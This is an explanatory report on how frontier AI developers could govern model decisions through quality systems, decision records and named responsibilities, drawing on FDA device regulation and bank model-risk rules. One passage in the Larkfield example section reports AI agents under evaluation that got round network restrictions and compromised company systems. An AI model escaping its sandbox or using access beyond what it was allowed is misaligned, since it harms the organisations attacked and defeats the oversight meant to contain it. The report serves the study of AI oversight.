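# Organisational model governance for AI developers: quality management systems, records and assigned responsibilities

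## What is organisational model governance?

Organisational model governance is the set of rules by which a company that builds AI models makes decisions about them. The rules cover who decides what to train, what to release and when to withdraw it, what evidence and records each decision requires, and who checks the decisions afterwards. The companies that matter most are frontier developers, which train general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability. A regulator can set limits for their models, such as a maximum score on a test of dangerous skills. It can also set requirements for the company itself, such as following a written procedure for release decisions, keeping evidence of each decision, and making a senior person responsible for it.

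### Governing a company and testing a model

A model evaluation measures something about a model, such as whether it can help someone write malware or how often it refuses dangerous requests. Governance concerns who chooses the evaluation, who reads the result, and who, if anyone, has the authority to delay a release because of it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between technical and institutional control. Technical control exists if people can in fact monitor, constrain or stop an AI system. Institutional control exists if identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that they should. A technical control such as an off-switch gives little protection if nobody knows who is allowed to use it.

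In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call it an abstraction error to draw conclusions about a whole company from tests of one model. They argue that risk arises from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, and that a model can do harm even if the company only uses it internally.

There is also a practical argument for regulating the company rather than the model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give the example of o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024 and that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. A Californian bill of that year would almost certainly not have covered it, because the bill applied only to models above a set amount of training computation. A rule that applies to the developer does not require lawmakers to guess which property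 of a model will matter next year. It can also cover activities that are not tied to a particular model, such as guarding secret algorithms or watching for sabotage by insiders. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that American law already regulates companies in this way in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification of AI risks for auditors, ranks governance as the primary failure mode in real incidents, with systems discriminating because no process required a fairness check before deployment. This ranking should carry only moderate weight because it is a judgement from audit experience, and discrimination is quite different from the severe risks that frontier developers worry about.

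Good paperwork does not show that a company manages its risks well. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and incident-handling policies but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched when attackers broke in during 2017. Gomez and colleagues therefore want auditors to look at the model, the systems around it and the company's decision-making. Reviewing the decision-making is the cheapest of these, and its findings stay valid longest, but it cannot show that a safety filter works.

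### The basic terms

There is no agreed definition of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues include general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, while Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, counts models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Governments use other terms. US Executive Order 14110 referred to "dual-use foundation models", and the EU's AI Act refers to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that these terms overlap but are not synonymous. Each law also sets its own numerical threshold. Few companies develop such models under any definition, and Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number at five to ten in the United States.

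A quality management system (QMS) is the set of documented policies, procedures, roles and checks that an organisation uses to make sure what it produces meets set requirements. Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO, the international federation of national standards bodies. ISO's *Quality management systems* (2015) describes a QMS as the activities by which an organisation identifies its objectives and determines the processes and resources needed to reach them. (ISO's *Quality management* (2026) replaced that edition in May 2026 and changed some definitions.) ISO counts unintended effects on people other than the customer as part of a product's quality, so a QMS can cover safety, but the developer has to include it. For example, a developer could have an excellent QMS for response speed that doesn't address cyberattacks.

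A procedure sets out what people should do, and a record is evidence, made at the time, that somebody did it. The ISO definition, which the European Union Agency for Railways reproduces in its glossary, distinguishes information that an organisation creates in order to operate from evidence of the results it achieved. *ISO9001 2015 Guidance on Documented Information* (2019) lists procedures, organisation charts and test plans among the working documents, and describes records as proof that the organisation must retain. For example, a company can easily have a procedure requiring two people to review every release without having a record of the reviews, such as a dated note naming the two people who reviewed the release of 3 March.

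The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines *verification* as confirming by objective evidence that a thing meets its specified requirements. Its *validation* entry refers instead to the requirements of a specific intended use. In 1984 the software engineer Barry Boehm summarised verification as "am I building the product right?" and validation as "am I building the right product?", questions reprinted in GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems*. Suppose a specification requires a filter to block 99 per cent of a fixed list of dangerous requests. Engineers verify the filter by running it on the list. To validate it, they must find out whether it stops real attackers, who will word their requests differently from those on the list.

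A company's own rules are checked in much the same two ways. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must reassess their safety frameworks at least once a year after a model goes on the market, examining both whether they followed the framework and whether it was adequate for the risk.

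In an audit, an auditor judges something (a set of accounts, a model, a company's decision-making) against criteria set beforehand. Internal audit has a narrower meaning in corporate governance. Schuett describes it as a team inside the company that evaluates its risk management, controls and governance, and reports to the board of directors instead of senior management. An external auditor comes from outside the company.

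The board sets strategy, oversees risk and can replace senior executives. Executive management (the chief executive and senior managers) runs the company from day to day. EU texts use the term "management body" for both, and ASIS International, an association of security professionals, lists that body's supervisory and executive functions as separate levels of responsibility under the Code. This separation can leave the board poorly informed, because non-executive directors work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. Schuett warns that executives may tell the board only what they think it wants to hear.

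### A fictional release

In this invented case, a frontier developer called Larkfield has a model in public use and has trained an update that writes better software and can work unattended for hours. Larkfield wants to release the update in two weeks. Its frontier AI framework, a written policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks, sets a threshold for cyberattack skill. If a model completes ten or more of forty test attacks, Larkfield may release it only with stronger safeguards, which would take six weeks to build. The current model completes four of the attacks. The update completes eleven on one run and eight on a repeat.

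Both runs are sound. A model's output varies between attempts, and chance could easily produce a gap of three. The average, nine and a half, is below the threshold but the higher score is above it, and the framework has no rule for repeated runs.

Larkfield's staff make decisions about this update from training until long after release. The Code of Practice likewise spreads assessment over a model's life, with lighter evaluations at chosen trigger points and a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market. At each of the points below, something goes wrong at Larkfield even though the test results are accurate.

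1. Training. Researchers add hacking exercises to the training material because these also improve ordinary programming. Nobody tells the people who will test for cyberattack skill. A release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, as Rosenbacke and colleagues observe, and earlier ones like this can make it all but inevitable.

2. Choosing the tests and the pass mark. Since Larkfield never wrote down how to treat repeated runs, its staff will settle the question after seeing the scores. Rosenbacke and colleagues would borrow a remedy from medical trials, where researchers write down beforehand what counts as a pass.

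3. Reporting the result. The tester reports both runs. Her manager's summary for the executives gives the average and the words "below threshold", and the eleven drops out of sight. Schuett expects this sort of pressure where the people who develop a model also evaluate it: they have strong reasons to ship quickly and may, consciously or not, play down a worrying result.

4. Reviewing it. A safety reviewer sees the raw scores and asks for the six weeks. The head of product overrules him on the phone, and neither of them writes anything down. Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors look for releases that went ahead despite documented, unresolved safety concerns. At Larkfield an auditor would find none.

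5. Deciding on release. The safety committee "notes" the update. The head of product takes that for approval, while the chief executive assumes that the committee would have refused if it had seen a problem. Each of them can truthfully deny having made the decision.

6. Changing the model after the tests. Three days before release an engineer retrains the update slightly, because early customers complained that it refuses harmless requests. The model on sale is no longer the model that Larkfield tested. An auditor could catch this by a cryptographic comparison of the two versions, another of the checks that Gomez and colleagues list.

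7. Monitoring. Support staff notice accounts that use the model to probe company networks, and file the reports under spam. When a security analyst finally connects them, Larkfield's routine deletion schedule has already erased the logs.

8. Stopping. An engineer could restore the old version within an hour. She does not know whether she may do so without the chief executive, who is on a flight.

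Delays like the one in monitoring do occur. Between May and July 2026, AI agents being evaluated at OpenAI got round network restrictions and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers saw some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. To guard against such gaps, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* says developers must document information before any serious incident, because the relevant facts are often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time the company becomes aware of one.

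### Quality system, records and responsibilities

Organisational model governance consists of a quality management system, records, and responsibilities assigned to particular people. At Larkfield, none of these would have been enough without the other two.

A QMS would normally include change control, the rule that no change to a released product takes effect until someone has assessed, approved and recorded it. Under that rule, the engineer's late retraining would have sent the update back to the testers. But someone must be responsible for approving changes, and published policies can be vague about who that is. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25 per cent for its account of the company's governance structure. The framework set out a fairly clear process (plan, evaluate and mitigate, decide) but didn't give enough detail on which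 bodies take part.

The overruled reviewer needed a decision record, which is a dated account of the choice, the evidence, the objections, the reasons and the person who decided. Rosenbacke and colleagues would also include whether anyone could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. They want the company to write the record before it acts, because an objection logged later could not have changed anything. Records depend on procedures, because nobody notices that a record is missing unless a procedure required one. This is why the phone call at Larkfield left no visible gap in the records. Records also depend on responsibilities. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "if the record can change nothing, the name is decoration," so someone must have the power to act on what the record contains.

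Larkfield had a safety committee, which would have looked like a safeguard on an organisation chart. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of large language models, says the main limitation of governance structures is that a committee may exist and meet without any recorded instance of it changing a deployment decision. Only records can show whether it ever has, so Gomez and colleagues suggest that auditors look for documented cases in which a company's safety framework halted or materially changed a decision. If auditors find none, the committee's influence remains unproven, though it has not necessarily failed, because a young company may not have faced a hard case yet. To use its authority, a committee also needs a procedure that brings it both raw scores while there is still time to say no.

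These arrangements are older than frontier AI. ISO wrote its quality vocabulary for organisations of any size or business model, and Gomez and colleagues note that internal audit is standard in listed companies, financial firms and public institutions. Banks and medical device makers are a useful comparison because their regulators already require such arrangements. AI developers also look to older regimes. When Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, it cited bank supervision as a model. These comparisons matter because, as *LAAF* notes, organisational mechanisms of this kind are well established in neighbouring fields, but there are still few evaluations of how they work in AI.

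## How does quality management work for medical devices?

US law has required medical device makers to run a quality system since December 1978. The original rules covered manufacture, packing, storage and installation but not design, so a company could comply fully and still consistently make a badly designed device. Today's rules apply from the planning of a new device through the handling of complaints after sale.

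### From general standards to a device rule

In January 1990 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published a study of recalls, in which companies correct or withdraw products already on the market. Looking at recalls from October 1983 to September 1989, the FDA attributed about 44 per cent of the quality problems behind voluntary recalls to design mistakes, which adequate controls might have prevented. It cited this figure in *Medical Devices; Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP) Final Rule; Quality System Regulation* (1996), the rule that imposed such controls.

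Design faults caused over 90 per cent of software recalls from 1983 to 1991, usually because nobody had validated the software before routine production. That is partly a matter of definition, since copying software introduces few manufacturing faults. Another FDA account attributes 45 to 50 per cent of all device recalls between 1985 and 1989 to design. The estimates roughly agree, but they rest on the agency's own classification of causes, and they can't show how many of those faults better procedures would have prevented.

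Congress responded with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which let the FDA regulate design as well as production. The agency modelled its new rule on ISO 9001, a standard that sets quality management requirements for organisations in any industry, and on a draft of ISO 13485, which adapts those requirements to medical devices. ISO 9001 was formally voluntary, but companies that relied on it to satisfy European device law had to follow it. The FDA's *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) recounts how ISO 13485 began as a supplement to ISO 9001 and became a standalone standard.

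The 1996 rule became known as the Quality System Regulation, or 21 CFR 820 after its place in the Code of Federal Regulations. Because no single rule could prescribe how to build everything from surgical gloves to ventilators, manufacturers had to write and follow procedures suited to their own products. The FDA defined "establish" as define, document and implement, so a procedure that existed only on paper was a violation. The industry wanted to keep its flexibility. When the FDA circulated draft guidance on design controls in March 1996, most comments complained that it was too prescriptive, and the agency rewrote it around principles.

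If a manufacturer breaks the quality rules, its device is legally "adulterated", even if it works perfectly. Companies asked for time to adapt, so for a year from June 1997, FDA inspectors examined design controls and reported shortcomings without imposing penalties.

### Design controls and the design history file

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. Design controls apply to classes II and III and to a few class I products, including devices automated with software. An infusion pump, which delivers drugs or fluids into a patient's vein at a set rate, can illustrate the design control steps that the FDA issued in 1996.

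Work starts with a plan that assigns responsibilities and describes how the groups involved will work together. The team then identifies what users need. A nurse, for example, needs to know quickly if air has got into the tube, because a large bubble in the bloodstream can kill. Engineers turn this need into *design inputs*, which are requirements precise enough to test, such as an alarm before 0.1 millilitres of air has passed the sensor. Requirements can conflict (a very sensitive alarm will also go off for harmless bubbles), so the company had to have a procedure for resolving conflicts and ambiguities. A designated person then approved the inputs with a signature and a date.

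*Design outputs* are what the team makes from the inputs, such as drawings, software and specifications. The company had to set acceptance criteria for them and identify which outputs the device needed to work properly. For the pump, these would include the air sensor and the code that reads it.

The company held formal *design reviews* at planned stages. Each review had to include someone from every department concerned with that stage and at least one person with no direct responsibility for it. The company recorded the date, the design and the reviewers' names. At Larkfield, this would have left a record of the safety reviewer's objection, but it might not have changed the decision, because the rule did not give the independent participant a veto.

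*Verification* meant checking the outputs against the inputs. Testers might inject measured bubbles into the pump's tube and time the alarm. For *validation*, the company had to test early production units or their equivalents in real or simulated use and, where appropriate, validate the software and analyse risks. Testers on a simulated ward might discover that nurses confuse the air alarm with the low-battery alarm. Validation depends on a stated intended use, which is one reason people disagree about applying device rules to general-purpose AI.

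*Design transfer* is the step from the development team to production. The company must make sure its production specifications match the design, which for software means installing the version that the testers approved. Under change control, the company had to validate or verify each later design change before putting it into effect.

Manufacturers kept the records of all this in a *design history file*, which had to show that they had developed the design according to the approved plan and the regulation. They also kept a device master record, which held the specifications and procedures for making the device, and a device history record, which held the production history of each batch or unit. If a pump failed, investigators could use these records to find out whether the design was wrong or the factory had departed from it.

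### Management, complaints and corrective action

The 1996 rule required senior management to set a quality policy, provide enough trained staff, and review the whole quality system at defined intervals. Senior management also had to appoint, in writing, a manager with authority over the system and responsibility for reporting on its performance, who could also hold another job. Article 17 of the EU AI Act now requires many of the same arrangements from providers of high-risk AI systems.

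Companies had to audit their own quality systems, using people who were not directly responsible for the work they were checking. The audit report went to the managers in charge of that work. Schuett recommends a report to the board for AI developers, but the rule did not require one, so directors might never hear of a serious problem.

A complaint is any written, electronic or spoken claim that a device on the market is deficient. A designated unit had to log every complaint, including those made by phone, and decide whether to investigate. If it chose not to, it had to record the reason and the name of the person responsible for the decision.

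Complaints feed into corrective and preventive action (CAPA), the procedure for finding and fixing the causes of faults. Staff look for problems in complaints, service records, audit reports and returned products, using statistics where necessary to detect recurring ones. They investigate the cause, choose a remedy, and test whether it works and whether it harms the device in some other way. Finally, they record the change in procedure, inform the people responsible for quality, and send the findings to management review.

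The FDA distinguishes a correction, which deals with a fault, from a corrective action, which removes the fault's cause. Replacing a pump's faulty sensor is a correction. If the sensors fail because a supplier changed its glue, the corrective action might be a new purchasing specification. A manufacturing process can also have a problem that needs investigating, even if the company throws away every bad part. In one of the agency's examples, a company must investigate when a moulding process's reject rate rises from its normal 5 per cent to 10 per cent.

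A company can sometimes release a product that does not meet its specification, but someone must justify the exception in writing and approve it. The FDA wants scientific evidence behind the justification and warns that these exceptions should not become accepted practice.

### What an inspector does with the records

The FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026) tells investigators to review injury and malfunction reports, past recalls and consumer complaints before they visit a factory, and to work out how the device could harm someone. They use those risks to choose which records to read. The inspection covers six areas: management oversight, design and development, change control, production, purchasing, and measurement and improvement, which includes complaints and corrective and preventive action (CAPA). On a routine visit, investigators examine at least one topic in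 each area. For a company with no inspection history, they cover a longer, fixed list of topics.

Inspectors often follow one record to another. An inspector who sees a cluster of complaints about air alarms might ask for the investigation, then the design change that followed, and then check that the company tested the change before approving it.

FDA inspectors' formal observations on design must concern whether a company's procedures are adequate and whether staff followed them. Inspectors may not cite a company because they think the design itself is unsafe or ineffective. If they doubt the design of a device that needs the FDA's full premarket approval, they take those doubts to the agency's product reviewers. The American system thus examines the organisation and judges the product separately, and it relies on both. A frontier AI rule that copied only the quality system would leave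 out the product review.

Inspectors can read a device's design records only once the device is on the market or the company has taken a step towards selling it, such as asking an ethics board to review a clinical study or applying to the FDA for authorisation.

After an inspection, the FDA decides whether no action is needed, the company can correct the problems voluntarily, or official action is needed. Failing to assess the risks of design changes before making them can put a company in the most serious category. Companies should reply in writing within 15 business days. The FDA usually prefers voluntary correction, which it demands mainly through warning letters, but it can also detain devices. Companies can be fined for breaking the quality rules only if they depart from them significantly or knowingly, or create a risk to public health.

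### What changed in February 2026

On 2 February 2026 the Quality Management System Regulation replaced the 1996 rule. The new text is much shorter because it incorporates the 2016 edition of ISO 13485 by reference, which gives the standard the force of law. The FDA added some requirements, for example on complaint records and labelling. Many manufacturers had been complying with both the American rule and the ISO standard, and the FDA estimated that merging the two would save about $532 million a year after costs.

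The FDA considers the old and new requirements substantially similar overall, but it declined to publish a line-by-line comparison, so companies had to identify the differences in wording themselves. The design history file is now the "design and development file", and the device master record is now the "medical device file". Corrective action and preventive action have separate clauses. The old rule explicitly mentioned risk management only under design validation, but the new standard covers it throughout. The FDA also dropped a proposal to require everyone who approved a record to sign and date it.

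Access to internal reports changed more. Under the 1996 rule, inspectors could not routinely read a company's internal audits, supplier audits or management reviews. They could only ask an executive to certify in writing that the company had carried them out and taken any necessary corrective action. The FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) confirms that inspectors can now read all of these, including reports from before the change. The agency says it made the change because manufacturers already show these reports to other regulators. Auditors may write less frankly if they expect an inspector to read their reports, but it is too early to tell whether they do.

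A company certified to ISO 13485 is still subject to inspection. When ISO revises its standards, American law does not change unless the FDA adopts the new edition through rulemaking. The FDA's regulation still takes its definitions from ISO's 2015 vocabulary, which has been superseded.

### A software change to an infusion pump

In this invented example, a manufacturer wants to reduce false air alarms on a pump that hospitals already use. The pump sounds its alarm as soon as the sensor detects any air, so tiny, harmless bubbles set it off. Nurses have started to silence the alarm without looking.

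| Step | What the company does | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The complaints unit logs 40 false alarms in two months. An engineer proposes that the pump wait until it has detected air for half a second. | Complaint files; change request with the engineer's name and reasons |
| Assessment | The team lists the requirements, tests and instructions that the change affects. It notes that a longer wait will let more air through. | Impact assessment; updated risk file |
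| Regulatory decision | Regulatory staff conclude that changing a safety alarm requires a new FDA clearance. | Dated decision with reasons |
| Inputs | The team keeps the limit of 0.1 millilitres of air and adds a limit on false alarms. | Approved requirements |
| Outputs | Programmers write the new code and set acceptance criteria. | Code version and specification |
| Review | An engineer from another product works out that at the pump's top rate, 1,200 millilitres an hour, about 0.17 millilitres would pass in half a second. The team cuts the wait to a fifth of a second at rates above 600. | Minutes with the date, names, problem and decision |
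| Verification | Testers inject measured bubbles at slow, medium and top rates. | Test report with the version, method, date, testers and results |
| Validation | Nurses use updated pumps on a simulated ward. | Validation report |
| Approval | The FDA clears the change. The head of quality checks the earlier records and approves the release. | Clearance letter; dated approval |
| Transfer and release | Technicians install the tested version. The company decides whether it must report the update to the FDA as a correction. | Version and pump identifiers; the report, or the reasons for not reporting |
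| Follow-up | After three months an analyst counts false alarms and looks for cases of missed air. | Effectiveness check for management review |

The outside engineer's calculation takes a few minutes and prevents a dangerous release. Testing at the top rate would probably have caught the same mistake, but only after the programmers had finished their work. The meeting minutes also record the reason for the two waiting times. Without that record, a programmer might simplify the code five years later and bring the danger back.

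Under the general test that the FDA gives its inspectors, a company needs a new submission if a change to a device could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, or if it makes a major change to the device's intended use. The manufacturer initially makes this judgement itself, and an inspector may later disagree.

### Agreeing changes in advance

Requiring a new submission for every significant change is less practical for AI software, which a developer may want to retrain several times a year, than for a device such as a pump. In December 2022 Congress therefore allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes future changes when it applies to market the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided it follows the plan.

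In guidance on planned changes to AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. For example, a company that sells software for detecting collapsed lungs on chest X-rays might write a plan that allows retraining on images from new brands of scanner. The protocol would specify where the images come from, how the company keeps test images out of the training data, and how well the new version must perform before release. If the retrained version missed more collapsed lungs than the protocol allowed, the company could not release it under the plan. Retraining the software to find tumours would change its intended use and require a new submission.

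The ordinary quality system, including its record-keeping requirements, still applies to each update. The plan adds a pass mark that the company and its regulator agree on before anyone has seen the results. However, a company can only plan for changes that it can foresee and knows how to test.

### Evidence from recalls

Recalls are the most accessible measure of how well the device regime works, but they are hard to interpret. A recall means that a faulty product reached the market and also that somebody noticed and acted, so a better complaints system can increase the number of recalls.

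This problem is older than the design controls. GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, examined 1,635 recalls from 1983 to 1988. There were never more than 200 a year before 1985, and afterwards the number stayed near or above 300. The increase could have come from a new reporting rule, more complex devices or closer FDA surveillance, and GAO could not separate their effects. Recalls rose again, by 97 per cent, between fiscal years 2003 and 2012. The FDA attributed this increase to its own safety efforts and to greater awareness among companies, some of which it had cited for reporting violations.

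The causes of recalls are not much more helpful. GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* attributed almost 75 per cent of the 1980s recalls to design and production problems. StarFish Medical's *Recommended FDA report*, an engineering company's summary of an FDA study written after design controls came in, attributes more than 50 per cent to product design and manufacturing faults. The lower percentage does not necessarily show progress, because a smaller share of a larger total can still mean more faults.

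Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires the manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one but does not require a prospective trial in patients. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 FDA-cleared AI devices to the agency's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3 per cent). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the events.

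About 43 per cent of the recall events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. But recalled devices averaged three events each, and about 97 per cent of all the devices had no recall in their first year. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), and devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push publicly traded companies to launch too early. Sales volume, which the analysis did not adjust for, could also matter, since faults are easier to notice in a widely used product.

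The study cannot show what quality systems achieved. All the manufacturers sold devices under the same federal quality rules, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers did not measure how well each company followed the rules. They counted only clinical testing described in public FDA summaries as "validation." A company whose summary described no such testing could still have carried out the design validation that the quality rules require and kept the results in its own files. The researchers also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. If a quality system caught a fault early and the company fixed it in a routine update, that success would not appear in the data.

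A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), found a weaker connection between clinical evidence and recalls. It followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43 had a recall. The recall rate was 7.8 per cent for devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 per cent for those with one, but the gap narrowed once the study adjusted for other characteristics. Devices with missing information about clinical studies then had an estimated 1.39 times the recall risk of those with a study, and the 95 per cent credible interval (0.84 to 3.52) included no difference. Products that combined software with hardware had over four times the risk of standalone software, so some of the recalls may have been due to ordinary equipment faults rather than AI.

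To measure the effect of quality systems, researchers would have to compare companies that run them well with companies that run them badly, for example by linking recalls to inspection results. The FDA is in the best position to do this, especially now that its inspectors can read internal audits.

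## How do banks govern models and hold managers to account?

Medical device rules cover products that a company sells, whereas banking supervisors were concerned with the calculations banks themselves use to decide whom to lend to, how to price investments and how much capital to hold against losses. A bank can harm itself by trusting a faulty calculation or by using a sound one for the wrong purpose. Model risk management is the practice of controlling this risk.

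In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, set out what they expected of banks in their *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of its covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). A third supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with guidance that keeps its main ideas but explains them in less detail.

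### What counts as a model

Under SR 11-7, a model is a method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theory to turn input data into numerical estimates. The model includes the input data and assumptions, the calculation, and the report that presents the result to managers. The inputs can be expert opinion, as long as the output is a number.

The Federal Reserve and OCC identified errors in a model and misuse of it as the two main sources of model risk. Suppose a bank builds a model to estimate how likely salaried homeowners are to default on their mortgages. If a programmer confuses monthly and yearly income, the model has an error. If the bank applies a correct version to self-employed landlords, it is misusing the model. Misuse can also occur without anyone making a bad decision, because a bank's customers can change gradually while the model stays the same.

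Banks also had to consider their models together. If the mortgage model and five others rely on the same house-price forecast, a mistake in the forecast will affect all six at once.

The regulators listed financial loss, poor decisions and damage to the bank's reputation as possible consequences, but not harm to people outside the bank, which is the main concern with frontier AI.

### Effective challenge and validation

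The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is *effective challenge*, which means critical analysis by informed, objective people who can get a model changed. It depends on incentives, competence and influence. A reviewer whose bonus depends on launching the model has the wrong incentives, and one who can't follow the statistics lacks competence. The safety reviewer at Larkfield understood the test scores but lacked influence. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggested that a bank could show influence by citing cases in which validation had changed a model or its use.

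People who use a model may also challenge it, but the regulators warned against relying on them to do so. Users rarely question a result that benefits them, and they may believe a model is safe because its results look good for the bank.

Validation is the main formal check. Generally, the people who validate a model should not have built it, use it, or have a stake in whether it passes. Developers can do some of the testing if an independent person reviews their work critically. Validation has three parts.

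Validators assess *conceptual soundness* by examining the model's design. They read the documentation, compare the method with alternatives, and check whether the data represent the bank's customers. They also change the inputs slightly to see whether the output changes sharply. If all the data for the mortgage model came from years of rising house prices, a validator should ask what the model predicts when prices fall.

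*Ongoing monitoring* begins when the bank starts to use the model. Staff check that the data are still accurate and that only approved people can alter the code. They compare the model's results with those of other models and track *overrides*, cases where an employee rejects the model's output. If loan officers often override the mortgage model and their decisions turn out better, the model probably needs revision.

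*Outcomes analysis* compares predictions with what happened. One form, back-testing, makes this comparison over a period that the developers did not use to build the model. Banks often back-test *value at risk* (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on all but the worst days. A portfolio with a one-day VaR of $100 million at 95 per cent confidence should lose more than that on about one trading day in twenty, or 12 or 13 days in a 250-day trading year. Thirty such days would suggest that the model understates the risk. The Federal Reserve and OCC also told banks to look for clusters, since twelve such days in one month would be worrying even if the yearly total was about right.

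Banks were expected to validate a model before first using it. If validators found significant defects, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only under very tight constraints, until the defects were fixed. The bank then had to review each model at least once a year and validate any material change.

### The inventory and the people responsible

SR 11-7 called for banks to keep a firm-wide inventory of models in use, in development or recently retired. Each entry was to give the model's purpose, any restrictions on its use, whether it was working properly, and any exceptions to policy. It was also to name the people responsible for developing and validating the model and give the dates of completed and planned validations.

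Documentation had to be detailed enough for someone unfamiliar with a model to understand how it worked and where it might fail. The Federal Reserve and OCC recognised that developers who know a model well may see little point in writing this down, so they told banks to give developers incentives to do it.

A bank's board of directors was ultimately responsible for model governance and had to keep model risk within limits it could accept, but it usually left senior management to run the system. Each model had an owner in the business unit that used it, who was accountable for its use and performance. Separate control staff managed validation and could restrict a model's use. They could also let a business unit skip normal validation temporarily, subject to safeguards such as a deadline and limits on use.

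Internal auditors checked whether the inventory was complete, whether validations happened on time, and whether the validators had the skill and standing to report problems. They did not repeat the validation. They reported to the board or its delegate, and any auditor who also validated models could not take part in the audit of the overall system.

### The London Whale

Nine months after the regulators issued SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase began using a model that failed in several of the ways they had described. The bank's Chief Investment Office invested surplus deposits, and its London traders also held credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Their positions were so large that rivals nicknamed one trader the London Whale.

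The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, according to *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. JPMorgan published its own account, the *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses*, in January 2013.

In mid-January 2012 the office's rising VaR pushed the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days. Executives temporarily raised the limit while the office waited for approval of a new VaR model that it expected to show less risk. When the new model came into use at the end of the month, the office's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although the traders had not halved their positions. They then increased them, and the Senate investigators found that the portfolio's face value rose from $51 billion to $157 billion in the first three months of the year.

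JPMorgan required an independent Model Review Group to approve the model. The group's staff noticed that the office calculated VaR by copying figures by hand between Excel spreadsheets. They described this process as error-prone but approved the model with an action plan for the office to automate the calculation. The task force found that the group had no basis for believing that the office could automate it in time, and nobody checked whether the office had done so. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC had described spreadsheets as particularly prone to model risk.

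One of the spreadsheets miscalculated how much rates had moved. It was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average, so every result was half what it should have been. If a rate rose from 2 to 3 per cent, for example, the spreadsheet gave a relative change of 20 per cent (1 divided by 5) instead of 40 per cent (1 divided by 2.5). The task force concluded that this error probably lowered the VaR.

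The task force gave several reasons why the review failed. The model's developer had never built a VaR model and had too little support. The review group asked for only limited back-testing and didn't analyse the results well enough. The task force also found some evidence that pressure from the investment office had rushed the group. In SR 11-7's terms, the reviewers had competence but too little influence, because they found a real defect and still approved the model without requiring a fix.

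Other controls were no more effective. The Senate investigators counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and warning levels between January and April 2012. When another risk measure projected a possible loss of $6.3 billion over a year, a senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage". The office's risk committee had met only three times in 2011.

JPMorgan returned to the old model in May and revised the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The losses came from the trades, but the new model removed a limit that might have stopped the traders from adding to them. JPMorgan's managers commissioned the task force, so it was not fully independent of them. The Senate report was more critical of the bank's leaders, and it also criticised the OCC for not following up on notices of the limit breaches and the new model. The investigators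 recommended that regulators look into any new model that substantially lowers a bank's estimate of its risk. In September 2013 American and British regulators fined JPMorgan about $920 million.

### The 2026 American guidance

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It keeps effective challenge and the three parts of validation but leaves much more to each bank's judgement.

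The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models may also need it. The definition of a model now covers only "complex" methods and excludes simple arithmetic in spreadsheets. JPMorgan's VaR model would probably still qualify because it was a complex statistical method, even though it ran in spreadsheets. Model risk now means adverse *financial* consequences and no longer includes damage to a bank's reputation. The Federal Reserve had already stopped examining banks for reputational risk in June 2025.

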